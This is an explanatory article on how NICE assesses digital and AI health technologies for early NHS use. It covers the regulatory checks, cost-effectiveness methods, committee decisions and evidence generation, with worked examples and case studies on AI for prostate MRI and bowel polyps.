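# NICE's early value assessment of digital and AI health technologies

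## What early value assessment is and where it came from

Early value assessment is the process the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses to decide whether the National Health Service (NHS) in England can start using a promising medical device, diagnostic test or piece of software before there is good evidence that it is worth the money. If NICE says yes, the NHS may use the product for a limited period, normally up to three years, on condition that the missing evidence is being gathered. NICE can then assess the product again for routine use. NICE launched the process as a pilot in 2022 and made it permanent in July 2025 under a new name, early-use assessment, though guidance published before the change keeps the old name.

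NICE is the public body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. It describes its founding mission as ending the "postcode lottery", in which the care patients get depends on where they live. Its strongest instrument is the technology appraisal, which deals mostly with medicines. If NICE recommends a technology through an appraisal, the NHS must pay for it. Early value assessment belongs to a different part of NICE, the HealthTech programme, which covers diagnostics, devices and digital products, including AI. NICE calls these non-medicine technologies. Early value assessment has a weaker legal basis, resting on NICE's own methods manual, and *NICE’s early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025) notes that its recommendations carry no funding mandate. Hospitals can choose not to use a product recommended this way.

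### Safety approval, digital checks and NICE's advice

A company that wants to sell X-ray-reading software to the NHS has to satisfy the medical device regulator and pass a digital checklist, separately from any assessment by NICE. These processes address different questions, although they are easy to lump together as "approval".

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device if it meets the definition in the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and the amount of scrutiny depends on its risk class. *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a background paper for a government call for evidence, sets out the steps. The maker of a low-risk device declares that it conforms. For medium-risk and high-risk devices, an independent organisation called an approved body reviews areas such as clinical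 evidence, risk management, manufacturing and instructions for use. The maker then registers the device with the MHRA and can sell it. After that, the maker must monitor how the device performs and report serious incidents, under rules that the MHRA strengthened in June 2025. A device that has passed carries a UKCA mark, the British sign of conformity, or its European counterpart, the CE mark. A maker that later changes the device must check that it still complies, which matters a good deal for software, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *UKCA marking requirements for medical devices*.

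A hospital can learn from all of this that the product is acceptably safe and performs as its maker claims, but not whether patients end up better off with it than without it, or whether the price is sensible. The rules for AI devices are likely to change soon. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) proposed a new framework in September, and the government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, as reported in Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

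The checklist is the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, or DTAC. The maker fills in a standard form for each version of its software, and the NHS organisation considering buying it checks the answers. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* lists five areas: clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (whether the product can exchange data with other NHS systems), and usability and accessibility. A revision in February 2026 cut the number of questions by a quarter. The form is not a legal requirement, but NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* says that buyers will look at it. NHS England also says that a product can meet the criteria and still be a poor purchase, so buyers have to judge value for money separately.

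That judgement is hard for one hospital to make on its own, and NICE takes it on. During the pilot, NICE accepted only products that had the safety mark, and digital products also needed DTAC approval, so in principle the basic questions are already settled when the assessment begins.

### What counts as value for money

The NHS has a limited budget, so spending on a new tool takes money from other patients' care. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost. A technology is cost-effective if the health it produces is worth at least as much as the health the same money would have produced elsewhere in the NHS.

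To compare an X-ray tool with a hip implant NICE needs a common unit, and it uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in a poorer state counts for less, according to a "utility value": a year at 0.7 is 0.7 of a QALY. NICE explains where these values come from. Patients fill in a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. A formula then turns the answers into a single number, using judgements from the general public about how good or bad different states of health would be. Analysts work out the costs and QALYs with the new technology and with current care, and take the ratio of the differences:

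incremental cost-effectiveness ratio = (cost of new − cost of current) ÷ (QALYs with new − QALYs with current)

NICE compares the cost per QALY with a threshold range. The standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 until the government raised it to £25,000 to £35,000. The new range took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, but it applies only to technology appraisals. In June 2026 NICE was still waiting to hear whether the government would extend it to other guidance, so early value assessments remain on the old range. An AI tool that costs £32,000 per QALY therefore falls above the old range, though a medicine at that cost can now fall within the new one.

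Cost-effectiveness is particularly hard to establish for diagnostic software. Suppose a hypothetical tool adds £30 to the cost of each scan. Most patients get nothing from it, a few get an earlier diagnosis, and the average gain is 0.001 QALYs, or roughly nine hours of full health per person. That comes to £30,000 per QALY, the top of the range. If the true gain is half that, the figure is £60,000 and the tool is poor value. A small accuracy study, which may be all the evidence a young company has, cannot distinguish between the two.

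### Too early, then too late

Companies have had little reason to do better. Lovell and colleagues point out that makers of medical technology have never had to estimate cost-effectiveness to enter the UK market. In early 2025 NICE quoted an MHRA figure of about 2 million registered products. Most of these are presumably items such as dressings and syringes that NICE doesn't need to assess, but digital products were arriving too, and the NHS had no clear guidance on which of them would make a real difference to patients. NICE gave this as its reason for creating the new route.

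The obvious alternative, waiting for proper trials and then doing a full assessment, runs into Buxton's law, that it is "always too early for rigorous evaluation until, unfortunately ...". Lovell and colleagues trace the law to a 1987 chapter by the health economist Martin Buxton on the evaluation of heart transplants. *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* explains the dilemma. A good evaluation needs enough patients already using the technology, but wide use is premature without firm data on the benefits. Holding the technology back until the data are in may leave patients without something that works.

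Software makes this worse because it changes during the study. By the time a three-year trial has results, the tested version may no longer be on sale, and hospitals may have signed contracts for a later one and retrained their staff to use it.

Early value assessment tries to get round the problem by giving a provisional answer now and a firm one when the evidence is in. Lovell and colleagues, whose group at the University of Exeter carries out these assessments for NICE, class it as a managed entry agreement, in which a health service adopts a product for a limited time, subject to more evidence. If the NHS waits for evidence, the company bears the financial risk, and patients lose out if the product turns out to be good. If the NHS adopts early, the risk moves to NHS patients, some of whom lose care because the money went on something that did not work. Lovell and colleagues call the choice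 between the two a judgement call. The approach also seems to depend on NICE still being able to reject the product at the second decision. If a hospital has rebuilt its service around a tool by the time NICE comes back to it, the firm decision comes too late, and the problem described by Buxton's law has only been delayed by three years.

### From pilot to permanent programme

In June 2022, three NICE directors introduced early value assessment to the digital health industry in *Panning for nuggets of innovation gold in the world of medtech* (Kusel, Salmon and Byron, 2022). They wrote that an "explosion in digital health products" had left NHS commissioners, who buy services, wondering how to identify what works. The first two pilots covered apps for depression and anxiety in children. NICE planned to start them that month and publish findings in October, much faster than a full evaluation.

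NICE set out the rules six months later in its *Early value assessment interim statement* (2022), whose appendix is dated 15 December. It promised at least ten pilots under a "test and learn" approach. NICE would try assessments of different lengths and different kinds of economic analysis, from a literature review to an early conceptual model, and then write a final manual based on what it had learned.

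The interim statement also set out four official aims:

- to focus on promising innovations that meet the needs and priorities of people and of the health and care system
- to give earlier access to useful innovations, through faster assessments and timely guidance
- to support adoption and evidence generation by working with partner organisations
- to check that the benefits materialise, and to ensure value for money

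The aims appear almost word for word in the chapter *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* of NICE's current manual. The second aim now adds that data collection continues while patients have access. In the fourth, NICE undertook in 2022 to "check the benefits of promising innovations are realised", but the current text says only "realise the benefits". The change may be only editorial, but it would be easier to hold NICE to a commitment to check.

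Mark Chapman, then NICE's interim director of medical technology, told the board that the pilot would have failed unless it changed how the UK evaluates medical devices as a whole, according to Citeline's *UK’s Early Value Assessment Pilot Is ‘Catalyst’ For Wider Change*. That change did come, though it is hard to say how much of it was due to the pilot. In December 2024 the board considered NICE's *HealthTech Manual* (2024), a plan to merge three programmes (for diagnostics, medical technologies and interventional procedures) into one and to drop the pilot label. The plan also removed the medical technologies programme's rule that a device had to save money to be recommended, so a device could cost more than current care if the extra health justified the extra cost.

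NICE consulted on the plan in February and March 2025 and heard from 37 organisations and individuals, 24 of them companies or consultancies. NICE's *HealthTech Manual post consultation* (2025) records that respondents welcomed the end of the cost-saving rule. They were less happy about NICE assessing devices with a version of its methods for medicines, and pointed out that many firms in the sector are small. NICE published the manual on 14 July 2025 but kept the interim statement in force for early assessments already under way (NICE, 2025), so guidance under the old name and rules continued to appear for some time.

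NICE has also renumbered its early value assessments. It first published them as "health technology evaluations", with HTE numbers, and has since moved them into a single HealthTech guidance series, with HTG numbers. For example, HTE24, on AI for skin lesions, is now HTG746, and NICE states that the guidance is the same. Older papers cite the HTE numbers.

### Three stages, and the numbers so far

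In the permanent programme, early assessment is one of three stages in a product's life at which NICE may evaluate it. NICE calls these early use, routine use and existing use. Early use is for promising products that still need evidence. Routine use is for products that may be ready for the whole NHS, and includes the second assessment of products that NICE has conditionally recommended. Existing use, which was added to the manual in October 2025, is for products the NHS already buys in bulk, such as colostomy bags, urinary catheters and hospital beds, and examines whether the NHS is paying too much for them. NICE decides which stage applies, and it added criteria to the manual after respondents to a later consultation asked how it does this.

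Lovell and colleagues counted 21 early value assessments published by NICE by 2 May 2025, 19 of which had led to recommendations for use with evidence generation. This is not a pass rate for products, because one assessment can cover from 1 to 14 of them, with an average of 4.6, and the committee can accept some and turn down others. *Adoption and Evidence Generation in NICE Early Value Assessments (EVA) for Medtech*, by Heptinstall, Wakhungu and Adkins, covers 23 evaluations from 2023 to 2025. On 19 June 2026, NICE's published list had 28 entries under early use, 117 under routine use and 8 under existing use. The early use figure is 7 more than the May 2025 count, an increase of about one every two months.

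Most early value assessments have nothing to do with AI. On 1 May 2026, NICE's AI topic list contained six early assessments of AI or algorithmic tools, which is 21% of the 28 assessments. The six cover radiotherapy planning, chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer, fractures on X-rays, skin lesions, fragility fractures of the spine, and spirometry, a breathing test. The list also includes two on robot-assisted surgery, which are not counted here because they are a different kind of technology. A seventh AI assessment, on heart ultrasound, was due on 20 May and, if published on time, would have raised the share to about a quarter by June. NICE has also published guidance on AI for stroke, lung nodules and bowel polyps through routes other than early value assessment.

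NICE is preparing more guidance on AI. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that draft guidance favoured five products. NICE had expected to publish the final version on 12 November.

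## Assessing a technology and reaching a recommendation

During the pilot, an early value assessment took about six months from scoping to publication. NICE's *Interim process and methods for early value assessment*, a chapter of the 2022 interim statement, allowed 8 weeks for defining the question and recruiting experts, 9 weeks for outside specialists to review the evidence, and 7 weeks for writing the guidance and consulting the public. Lovell and colleagues point out that this schedule is feasible only if the committee needs just one meeting.

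The permanent programme looks slower than the pilot. NICE (2025) gives typical lengths of about 10 weeks for scoping and 12 to 30 weeks for assessment across all its HealthTech guidance, with early assessments usually among the shorter ones. Consultation on the draft takes three weeks, and stakeholders then have three weeks to challenge the final version. Even with the shortest assessment, these stages take 28 weeks, excluding time for the committee to meet and NICE to write the guidance, compared with 24 weeks for the whole process during the pilot. NICE calls its figures illustrative, so some assessments may be faster.

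### Choosing the topic and setting the question

NHS England and other stakeholders suggest topics, and a prioritisation board at NICE chooses among them. According to Lovell and colleagues, most topics are low-risk, such as digital additions to existing rehabilitation or talking therapy services. NICE decides only at the end of scoping whether a topic will get an early assessment. It looks for products that the NHS hardly uses yet, that could meet a high unmet need (a serious problem for patients or the NHS), and that have recently gained regulatory approval or soon will. Every product in the group must also have limited evidence. If some already have good evidence, the topic is more likely to go to a routine-use assessment.

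The scope sets out which patients the assessment covers, how staff would use the product, what current care it would replace or support, and which outcomes to consider. NICE wants these to be the outcomes that matter for the decision, even if no one has measured them. These details matter because the committee can recommend a product only for the use in the scope. Software that helps a radiologist read an X-ray may need quite different evidence from software that prioritises X-rays for the radiologist to read.

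A company cannot keep its product out of an assessment by asking NICE to exclude it or by ignoring requests for information. Respondents to the early 2025 consultation objected that a company may know its evidence is not ready. NICE replied that hospitals may already be choosing between the products on the market, and that knowing how much evidence there is for each helps them. This seems right for the hospitals, though a small company can receive an unfavourable public verdict that it never sought. NICE can also include a product in the scope before the product has regulatory approval. In its reply to a second consultation, NICE (2025) said that it will not typically recommend such a product for use until it is approved.

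### Reviewing the evidence

NICE usually commissions an external assessment group (EAG), an independent academic or specialist team, to review the evidence and model the costs. In the pilot timetable, the EAG had seven weeks to draft its report and two to finalise it.

A full systematic review can take a year or more. Typically two people screen every study independently, grade each one with a formal checklist and, where possible, pool the results statistically. For early assessments NICE allowed the EAG to take several shortcuts:

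- One reviewer can select the studies and extract the data.
- Where there is a lot of literature, the EAG can search fewer databases or summarise existing reviews.
- The EAG discusses the likely biases in the key studies but does not have to do a full critical appraisal.
- It can describe the results in words, without a meta-analysis.
- It can use unpublished data from companies.
- If nobody has studied the product in the right patients, it can look at a broader range of evidence.

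The current manual keeps the general approach and refers to "pragmatic or rapid-review methodology". The EAG must now explain in its protocol (the published plan for the review) which steps it is leaving out and why.

NICE also tells EAGs to consider surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the results that patients care about. For fracture software, a surrogate might be the number of fractures that staff spot with its help. A company can measure that fairly quickly using old X-rays. It is harder to find out whether patients recover better, and that depends on whether the extra fractures needed different treatment.

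The committee normally judges each product on its own evidence. This matters particularly for AI, because two tools that do the same job may have been trained on different images and make different mistakes. NICE allows evidence from earlier versions of a product if the EAG comments on whether it is appropriate to use. Otherwise, there might be no usable evidence for software that changes often.

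### Estimating value for money

Few studies follow patients from a diagnostic test through to their later health, so the EAG has to combine several studies. One might show how many cancers a tool finds, another how doctors treat cancers found at that stage, and a third how long patients live. NICE calls this linked evidence modelling. Each link adds an assumption, and an error in any of them affects the final cost per QALY.

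In 2022 the minimum was a conceptual model, which sets out the structure of the calculation a later assessment will need but does not produce a result. NICE now says that the EAG should ideally estimate costs and effects with a working model, though the analysis can be more exploratory than in a routine assessment. NICE's Decision Support Unit, a research group at the University of Sheffield, gave EAGs more detailed advice in 2023. *Methods used in early value assessments for nice* (Johnson, Orozco-Leal and colleagues, 2025) summarises this advice, which is that EAGs should look for an existing model to reuse or else propose a conceptual model, ideally with a simple working version. The unit also warned that an oversimplified model using figures that were not chosen systematically could lead to the wrong conclusion about cost-effectiveness.

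When a key figure is missing, the EAG can use a threshold analysis to calculate what it would have to be for the product to be cost-effective. For example, the hypothetical tool that adds £30 to the cost of each scan would have to produce at least 0.0015 QALYs per patient, or about 13 hours of full health, to cost no more than £20,000 per QALY. Clinicians can judge whether 13 hours is believable even if nobody knows the true gain. The EAG can also calculate the highest price the NHS could pay for the product to remain cost-effective.

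The amount of modelling varies widely between assessments. Lovell and colleagues looked at nine that NICE published or updated between September 2024 and September 2025. Four had a new or adapted model, two had a cost analysis, one had a narrative summary of costs and outcomes, and two had only a conceptual model. The two with only a conceptual model were for AI software, one for skin lesions and the other for chest X-rays of people with suspected lung cancer. The assessment of AI for detecting fractures on X-rays was among the four with a new or adapted model.

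The two groups of products both read X-rays, but their economic evidence was very different. One likely reason is that the effects of a missed fracture usually show up within weeks or months, while the benefit of finding lung cancer earlier depends on treatment and survival over years. With a working model, a committee can test how the cost per QALY changes if the software is less accurate or more expensive than expected. A conceptual model shows which figures are missing but doesn't produce an estimate to test.

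### The committee's decision

The committee usually gets its papers a week before the meeting. NICE appoints up to about ten experts, who may include clinicians, patients, software specialists and people who buy services for the NHS. They answer questions in public and leave before the committee makes its decision in private. During the pilot, specialist members recruited for each topic took part in the decision. Some respondents in 2025 worried that people with direct experience of a condition would no longer have a say in the decision. NICE answered that it wanted the same arrangement across its committees, that observers would now be able to hear all the expert input, and that lay members would stay on the committees.

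Under the current manual, the committee considers three questions about each product:

1. Does it have plausible potential to address the unmet need?
2. Does it have plausible potential to offer value for money?
3. How far can the NHS manage the clinical, system and economic risks of using it now?

NICE sets no numerical threshold for "plausible potential". The phrase suggests a low threshold, but in explaining the value-for-money question, NICE tells the committee to assess whether the product "is expected to be cost effective", which sounds more like a better-than-even chance. Committees therefore have considerable freedom to decide the threshold themselves. Managing the risks can mean restricting how staff use the product, adding safety monitoring, or getting the company to cut the price or change how it charges.

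The answers lead to one of three recommendations:

| 2022 wording | Current wording | When it applies now | What the NHS can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally recommended for use while further evidence is generated | Use while further evidence is generated | The product could plausibly meet the need and offer value for money, and the risks are manageable | Pay for it from core funds for a limited period, while the company collects the evidence |
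| Recommended in research | More research is needed | It is too uncertain whether the product will meet the need or offer value for money | Use it only with company, research or other non-core money |
| Not recommended for use | Should not be used | The product will not meet the need or offer value for money | Not use it |

NICE changed the wording after using surveys and work with healthcare professionals to check whether readers understood what to do. The middle category is now clearer, because a busy manager could easily have mistaken "recommended in research" for a recommendation.

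The conditions have also become stricter. In 2022 a conditional recommendation required that the product could plausibly meet the need and was acceptable to use while evidence was gathered. Value for money was then only an aim of the programme, but it is now an explicit condition. After the 2025 consultation, NICE added a rule that before making a conditional recommendation, the committee must define the uncertainties it wants resolved and believe that resolving them is worthwhile and feasible, normally within three years.

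An early assessment cannot lead to a recommendation for routine use. Some respondents wanted that option for products whose evidence turns out to be good enough, but NICE replied that it considers this when it chooses the type of assessment at the end of scoping.

### How confident the committee needs to be

NICE tells committees to be more confident about value for money when early use involves large costs that the NHS cannot get back. A simple calculation shows why. It is an illustration, not a NICE formula. Suppose that a hospital can either adopt a tool now or wait for better evidence, and that:

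- p is the chance that the tool proves worthwhile
- b is the net benefit per year if it does, after subtracting what the same money would have achieved elsewhere
- l is the net loss per year if it does not
- K is the cost of installing and later removing the tool, which the hospital cannot recover
- T is the number of years of early use

If the same decisive evidence arrives either way, adopting now is better than waiting when

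T × (pb − (1 − p)l) > (1 − p)K

The left side is the expected gain during the years of early use. The right side is the expected waste. K counts only if the tool fails, because a hospital that waited would still have to pay to install a successful tool later. Rearranging gives the minimum chance of success:

p > (Tl + K) ÷ (Tb + Tl + K)

Suppose that over three years of early use, a tool gains the hospital £200,000 a year if it works and loses £100,000 a year if it doesn't. If K is zero, p has to be above one third, so it can make sense to adopt a tool that will probably fail. If K is £300,000, p has to be above one half, and if K is £900,000, above two thirds. At a 40% chance of success, the expected gain before counting K is £60,000. That is enough if the hospital can stop using the tool at no cost, but if K is £300,000, the expected waste of £180,000 exceeds the gain.

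A short trial period does not necessarily make early use safer, because it leaves less time for the benefits to make up for the set-up cost. With K at £300,000 and only one year of early use, the required chance rises from one half to two thirds. Reducing K is more useful than shortening the trial. A hospital that pays per scan and can leave at short notice risks much less than one that buys a five-year licence and rebuilds its IT system, which is presumably why NICE mentions alternative ways of charging.

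Recommending early use will often change what evidence becomes available. If the only way to get the data is to use the tool in the NHS, waiting achieves very little and the case for early use is stronger. If a good trial is already under way, a recommendation might damage it, because hospitals that can buy the tool may not want to risk being assigned to the control group. NICE tells committees to consider what existing studies will resolve and how a recommendation might affect those studies.

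Respondents to the 2025 consultation asked how committees should weigh the value of waiting against earlier access, and pointed to a published framework for doing this. NICE did not adopt it as a routine method, partly because some inputs, such as the cost of collecting the evidence, are not usually known at this stage. It did add text telling committees to consider irreversible costs, whereas in 2022 considering the cost of reversing a decision had been optional.

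### Consultation and challenges

NICE publishes the draft guidance, and anyone can comment within 15 working days. Companies have already had 10 working days to check the EAG's report and any model for factual errors. If the comments will not change the recommendations, the committee chair can decide, after consulting NICE staff, not to hold a second meeting. NICE does not normally accept new evidence at this point, so a company that waits to see the draft before submitting a study may be too late.

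A company that still disagrees has one more option, called resolution. Within 21 days of receiving the final draft, it can complain that NICE broke its own published process or made a factual error. It cannot use resolution to reargue the science, so it can challenge a misquoted statistic but not the committee's judgement that one statistic seemed more reliable than another. Serious complaints go to a panel of two NICE board members. In 2025, companies asked for a right of appeal like the one in technology appraisals, and NICE replied that resolution is the equivalent step.

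### What the assessors say about the methods

The two most detailed accounts of how these methods work in practice come from people who do the assessments. Johnson and colleagues are mostly at Newcastle University, and several of them had worked on at least one of three published assessments. Lovell and colleagues, at Exeter, had written five. Both groups know the work well, but they would also benefit from longer deadlines and clearer instructions.

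Johnson and colleagues reviewed every early value assessment that NICE had completed by 23 July 2024. There were 16, with 17 EAG reports, because a second group had redone one of them. One researcher extracted the methods from each report and another checked them, and nobody extracted data from an assessment they had worked on. They found that:

- in 11 reports, a single reviewer had screened the studies
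- 7 reports included or planned a formal critical appraisal, which NICE does not require
- 5 planned a meta-analysis if the data allowed
- 6 could not produce a full economic evaluation because there was not enough data
- only 2 involved patients or the public in the EAG's own work

Some of the smaller counts are unreliable. The abstract gives five cost-utility analyses (which use QALYs), while the main text gives seven. Johnson and colleagues also note that a step missing from a report may still have taken place. More worryingly, they found that EAGs often relied heavily on data from the companies, which have an obvious interest in the result, because so little had been published.

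Lovell and colleagues have three main complaints, one of which is about scope. Assessments often cover several products, patient groups and outcomes at once, and NICE has sometimes added products partway through. The EAG then has to change a protocol it has already published, which wastes work and increases the risk of bias. Lovell and colleagues suggest presenting the protocol to all stakeholders before companies submit evidence. NICE had turned down a similar request earlier in 2025, saying that stakeholders can already comment on the scope.

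Another concern is speed. Evidence on digital products comes largely from observational studies, which need more scrutiny than randomised trials and take longer to find and appraise, but EAGs have little time for this work. Lovell and colleagues would like NICE to require an assessment of bias, using a quick checklist. Some respondents to the 2025 consultation welcomed rapid reviews, while others wanted a full systematic review every time. NICE kept rapid reviews as an option. It told those who opposed NHS spending based on poor evidence that committees would still have to consider how far the evidence supports the likely benefits.

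The most serious complaint is about the economic models. The Exeter group could estimate cost-effectiveness for only three of the seven products in its assessment of digital therapies for depression. NICE tells committees to take irreversible costs into account, but the group says that NICE has no guidance for EAGs on how to quantify set-up costs such as training, IT integration and maintenance. The NHS is unlikely to recover these costs if it later stops using the product, and they make up much of K in the calculation above. The final price is often missing too, because negotiations tend to happen after the assessment.

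Lovell and colleagues think that an early assessment can identify clear cases, such as a cheap product with a large benefit or an expensive one with a doubtful benefit, but cannot give reliable estimates for products near the threshold. They conclude that "every carefully priced product will be a borderline case", because a company has a strong incentive to charge the most that the NHS will pay, which puts its product at the threshold.

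## Using the technology while the missing evidence is collected

### Permission to buy, but no duty

A conditional recommendation allows a hospital to pay for a product from its core budget, which also pays for staff, medicines and equipment. It does not require the hospital to buy the product.

Medicines have a more generous arrangement, even apart from the funding duty that comes with a technology appraisal. A promising medicine whose evidence is too uncertain may qualify for managed access, in which the Cancer Drugs Fund or the Innovative Medicines Fund pays for it while more data is collected. In 2025, respondents to a consultation asked for the same option for HealthTech. NICE replied in its *Update on recent consultations related to assessment of HealthTech* (2025) that early use is the comparable scheme but has no equivalent fund. A hospital that wants an early-use product must therefore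 pay for it itself.

The government is now extending technology appraisals, with their funding duty, to some devices, diagnostics and digital products through the National HealthTech Access Programme. NICE told its board in *Proposed update to PMG36 manual* (2025) that this would start "selective and small in scale". Ministers decide which products are appraised, and NICE expects the programme to make a small selection of high-impact technologies available across the whole health service. The first two topics are capsule sponge tests for oesophageal cancer and AI tools for identifying prostate and breast cancer, according to *NICE launches National Healthtech Access Programme* (2026) by BIVDA, the trade association for diagnostics companies. On 1 May 2026, NICE had two appraisals in progress on AI that helps pathologists examine tissue samples, one for prostate cancer and one for breast cancer,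 and had not set a publication date for either.

Going through an appraisal does not guarantee funding. A NICE appraisal committee can now recommend a HealthTech product for early use, but the NHS does not have to fund a product recommended this way. A company still needs good evidence before the NHS has to pay.

The number of hospitals that buy products after early guidance is harder to establish. *LEARNING WHILE USING*, a conference abstract, counted 12 early assessments that NICE published or updated between June 2025 and June 2026. They covered 89 products, and NICE recommended 41 of them for use with evidence generation. Hospitals may buy those 41 products, but the count does not show whether many hospitals use them or almost none do. NICE's routine checks on companies during the evidence period focus on their studies, not their sales. Low uptake would also damage the evidence, because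 a company cannot study its product in routine care if no hospital is using it.

### The evidence generation plan

Before the committee first meets, NICE assesses whether companies could realistically collect the missing evidence while the NHS uses the product. It considers whether they could resolve the main uncertainties within three years of publication, and how many new studies that would take. It allows longer only in exceptional circumstances. It also looks for anything that would help, such as a suitable database or a known source of funding.

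The committee then decides which uncertainties matter, and NICE publishes an evidence generation plan alongside the guidance. The plan suggests study designs but is not a protocol, so companies can choose a different approach. Lovell and colleagues explain that NICE classifies the evidence as "essential" or "supportive". Essential evidence often covers side effects, use of NHS resources, and how the product compares with current care. Supportive evidence often covers differences between patient groups, continued use of the product, and quality of life. Classifying quality of life as supportive is slightly odd because NICE needs it to calculate QALYs, although analysts can sometimes take the figures from other research.

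Most of the work falls to the company. NICE identifies the gaps, suggests how to fill them, and points out data sources, partners and funders that it knows about. The company has to:

- find hospitals willing to take part
- design and run the study, with research experts if necessary
- organise the funding
- monitor safety and report concerns
- give NICE the results in a usable form, ideally with data on individual patients

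A large imaging company probably has a department for this. A start-up with one product may not.

### Prostate scans: two years

NICE's draft guidance of 23 October 2026 on AI for prostate MRI is a recent example. The software highlights areas of a scan that might be cancer, and a radiologist reviews both the scan and the AI's results. pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* reported that NICE proposed two years of NHS-funded use for AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate. NICE wanted more research on two others, hProstate and mdProstate.

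The companies behind the five tools would have to provide evidence on:

- accuracy in real-world settings
- the number of biopsies
- waiting times for biopsy and diagnosis
- radiologists' capacity and workflow
- patient outcomes

Two years should be enough to collect most of the missing evidence. Hospitals can count biopsies and measure waiting times within months, although a change in the number of biopsies is hard to interpret on its own. Extra biopsies might find dangerous cancers that radiologists would have missed, or they might be unnecessary. Patient outcomes are harder to measure because some prostate cancers never cause symptoms and many grow slowly. Two years of data are unlikely to show whether the software helps men live longer, so NICE will probably still need a model to estimate the effect on survival at the re-evaluation.

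NICE published the draft guidance about ten weeks later than its planned date of 11 August, and it had still not published the final version in early December, judging by Healthcare Today's article. The article described the five tools as recommended "following" a two-year evidence generation period, but that period has not begun, because it starts when NICE publishes the final guidance.

### Bowel polyps: four years

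In March 2026 NICE gave companies four years to collect evidence on six AI tools for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The tools highlight polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. The three-year norm for early value assessment did not apply because NICE developed this as diagnostics guidance. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) drew on 70 studies, most of them randomised trials, which is far more than an early value assessment normally has. It also took longer to produce, 21 months from when NICE launched the topic in June 2024.

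Hospitals can use core funds to pay for the technologies while the companies collect evidence, and NICE then decides on routine use. NICE also warns hospitals to allow for a possible change in the recommendation when they negotiate contract lengths and licence costs.

Not all early value assessments allow three years for collecting the missing evidence. Of the 17 evidence generation plans that Lovell and colleagues found in May 2025, 11 allowed three years, three allowed two years, one allowed four, and two did not state a period.

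According to NICE, the six tools increase the proportion of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. But most of the extra adenomas are small, and small ones are less likely to develop into cancer. Even after 70 studies, nobody knows whether finding these extra adenomas prevents many cancers. In the draft plan, which covered five of the six tools, NICE recorded no evidence for any of the five on cancer rates after colonoscopy or on how the results change patients' treatment.

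NICE suggested three sources of evidence in the draft:

- **An existing study called FORE AI.** Researchers record colonoscopies from people in a trial called CONSCOP2 and run one of the tools, CADDIE, on the recordings. They follow the participants for three years to see how the polyps relate to later cancers.
- **An accuracy study.** Researchers compare what the AI finds with what an endoscopist finds alone, and check both against a reference standard.
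- **A cohort study with a historical control.** Researchers compare patients who had AI-assisted colonoscopies with earlier patients who did not. They count polyps removed, follow-up examinations and later cancers.

In the final guidance, NICE added CADDIE, the one tool missing from the draft's list of five. The committee thought any findings from FORE AI on the link between extra polyps and cancer would probably apply to the other tools. This avoids five companies repeating the same expensive study, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for another to pay for it.

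A historical control is cheap but provides fairly weak evidence. If endoscopists get better training at the same time as the AI arrives, improvements due to the training may be attributed to the software. NICE's final plan, *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, allows companies to use other designs, and NICE prefers well-conducted randomised trials for comparing treatment effects.

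Any study of cancer rates has to be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 in 1,000 people develop bowel cancer within three years of a colonoscopy and that AI prevents a fifth of these cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need roughly 117,000 people in each group. That is a good reason to use national endoscopy databases, as NICE suggests. The four-year period also looks tight. If every patient needs three years of follow-up, only one year is left to set up the study, do all the colonoscopies and analyse the results.

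### Monitoring and withdrawal

After publishing early-use guidance, NICE checks on the companies at set points:

| Time after publication | What NICE does |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Confirms that the company is cooperating and has begun generating evidence |
| 12 months | Can ask for a summary of progress, ideally with the study protocol |
| Every year after that | Expects a report on data collection, and can ask whether the company thinks it has enough evidence |

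Between these checks, the company should tell NICE about safety concerns, serious risks to the study, and product changes that affect the evidence. Such changes could be frequent for software.

NICE can withdraw or change the recommendation for an individual product at any time. Its possible reasons include that:

- the NHS can no longer get the product
- NICE cannot contact the company
- the company asks to withdraw
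- there are significant safety or regulatory concerns
- the company is not engaging in evidence generation
- the evidence will not resolve the essential uncertainties

So a company that could not keep its product out of the assessment can leave at this stage.

It is unclear how strictly NICE will use this power. NICE wrote in the polyp guidance that it "may revise or withdraw" the guidance if companies do not meet the conditions, but wrote in the accompanying plan that it "will withdraw" it. Under the draft plan, companies could also arrange an extension if their data was late, although NICE could still withdraw the guidance because of the delay. All six early value assessments of AI tools were still on NICE's list in May 2026, but NICE may have removed individual products, because it can do so and leave the rest of the guidance in place.

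### Funding and the quality of the data

Public money for these studies has been limited. According to Lovell and colleagues, the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) and a government unit, the Office for Life Sciences, put £7.8 million into seven projects through a single competitive round, about £1.1 million each. Nobody had confirmed another round when they wrote. By May 2025, 19 assessments had called for more evidence, so most companies had to find money elsewhere. Lovell and colleagues also point out that the NIHR's budget comes out of the NHS budget, so when the NIHR funds a study, the NHS pays for both the product and the research.

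Most of the plans rely on real-world evidence from routine care instead of dedicated randomised trials. This is cheaper, and it shows how a product performs with ordinary staff and patients, but a fair comparison is hard to find. Hospitals that adopt AI early may have better equipment or more enthusiastic doctors, and their patients might have done better without it. Analysts can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not easily for enthusiasm. Lovell and colleagues add that NHS datasets are limited.

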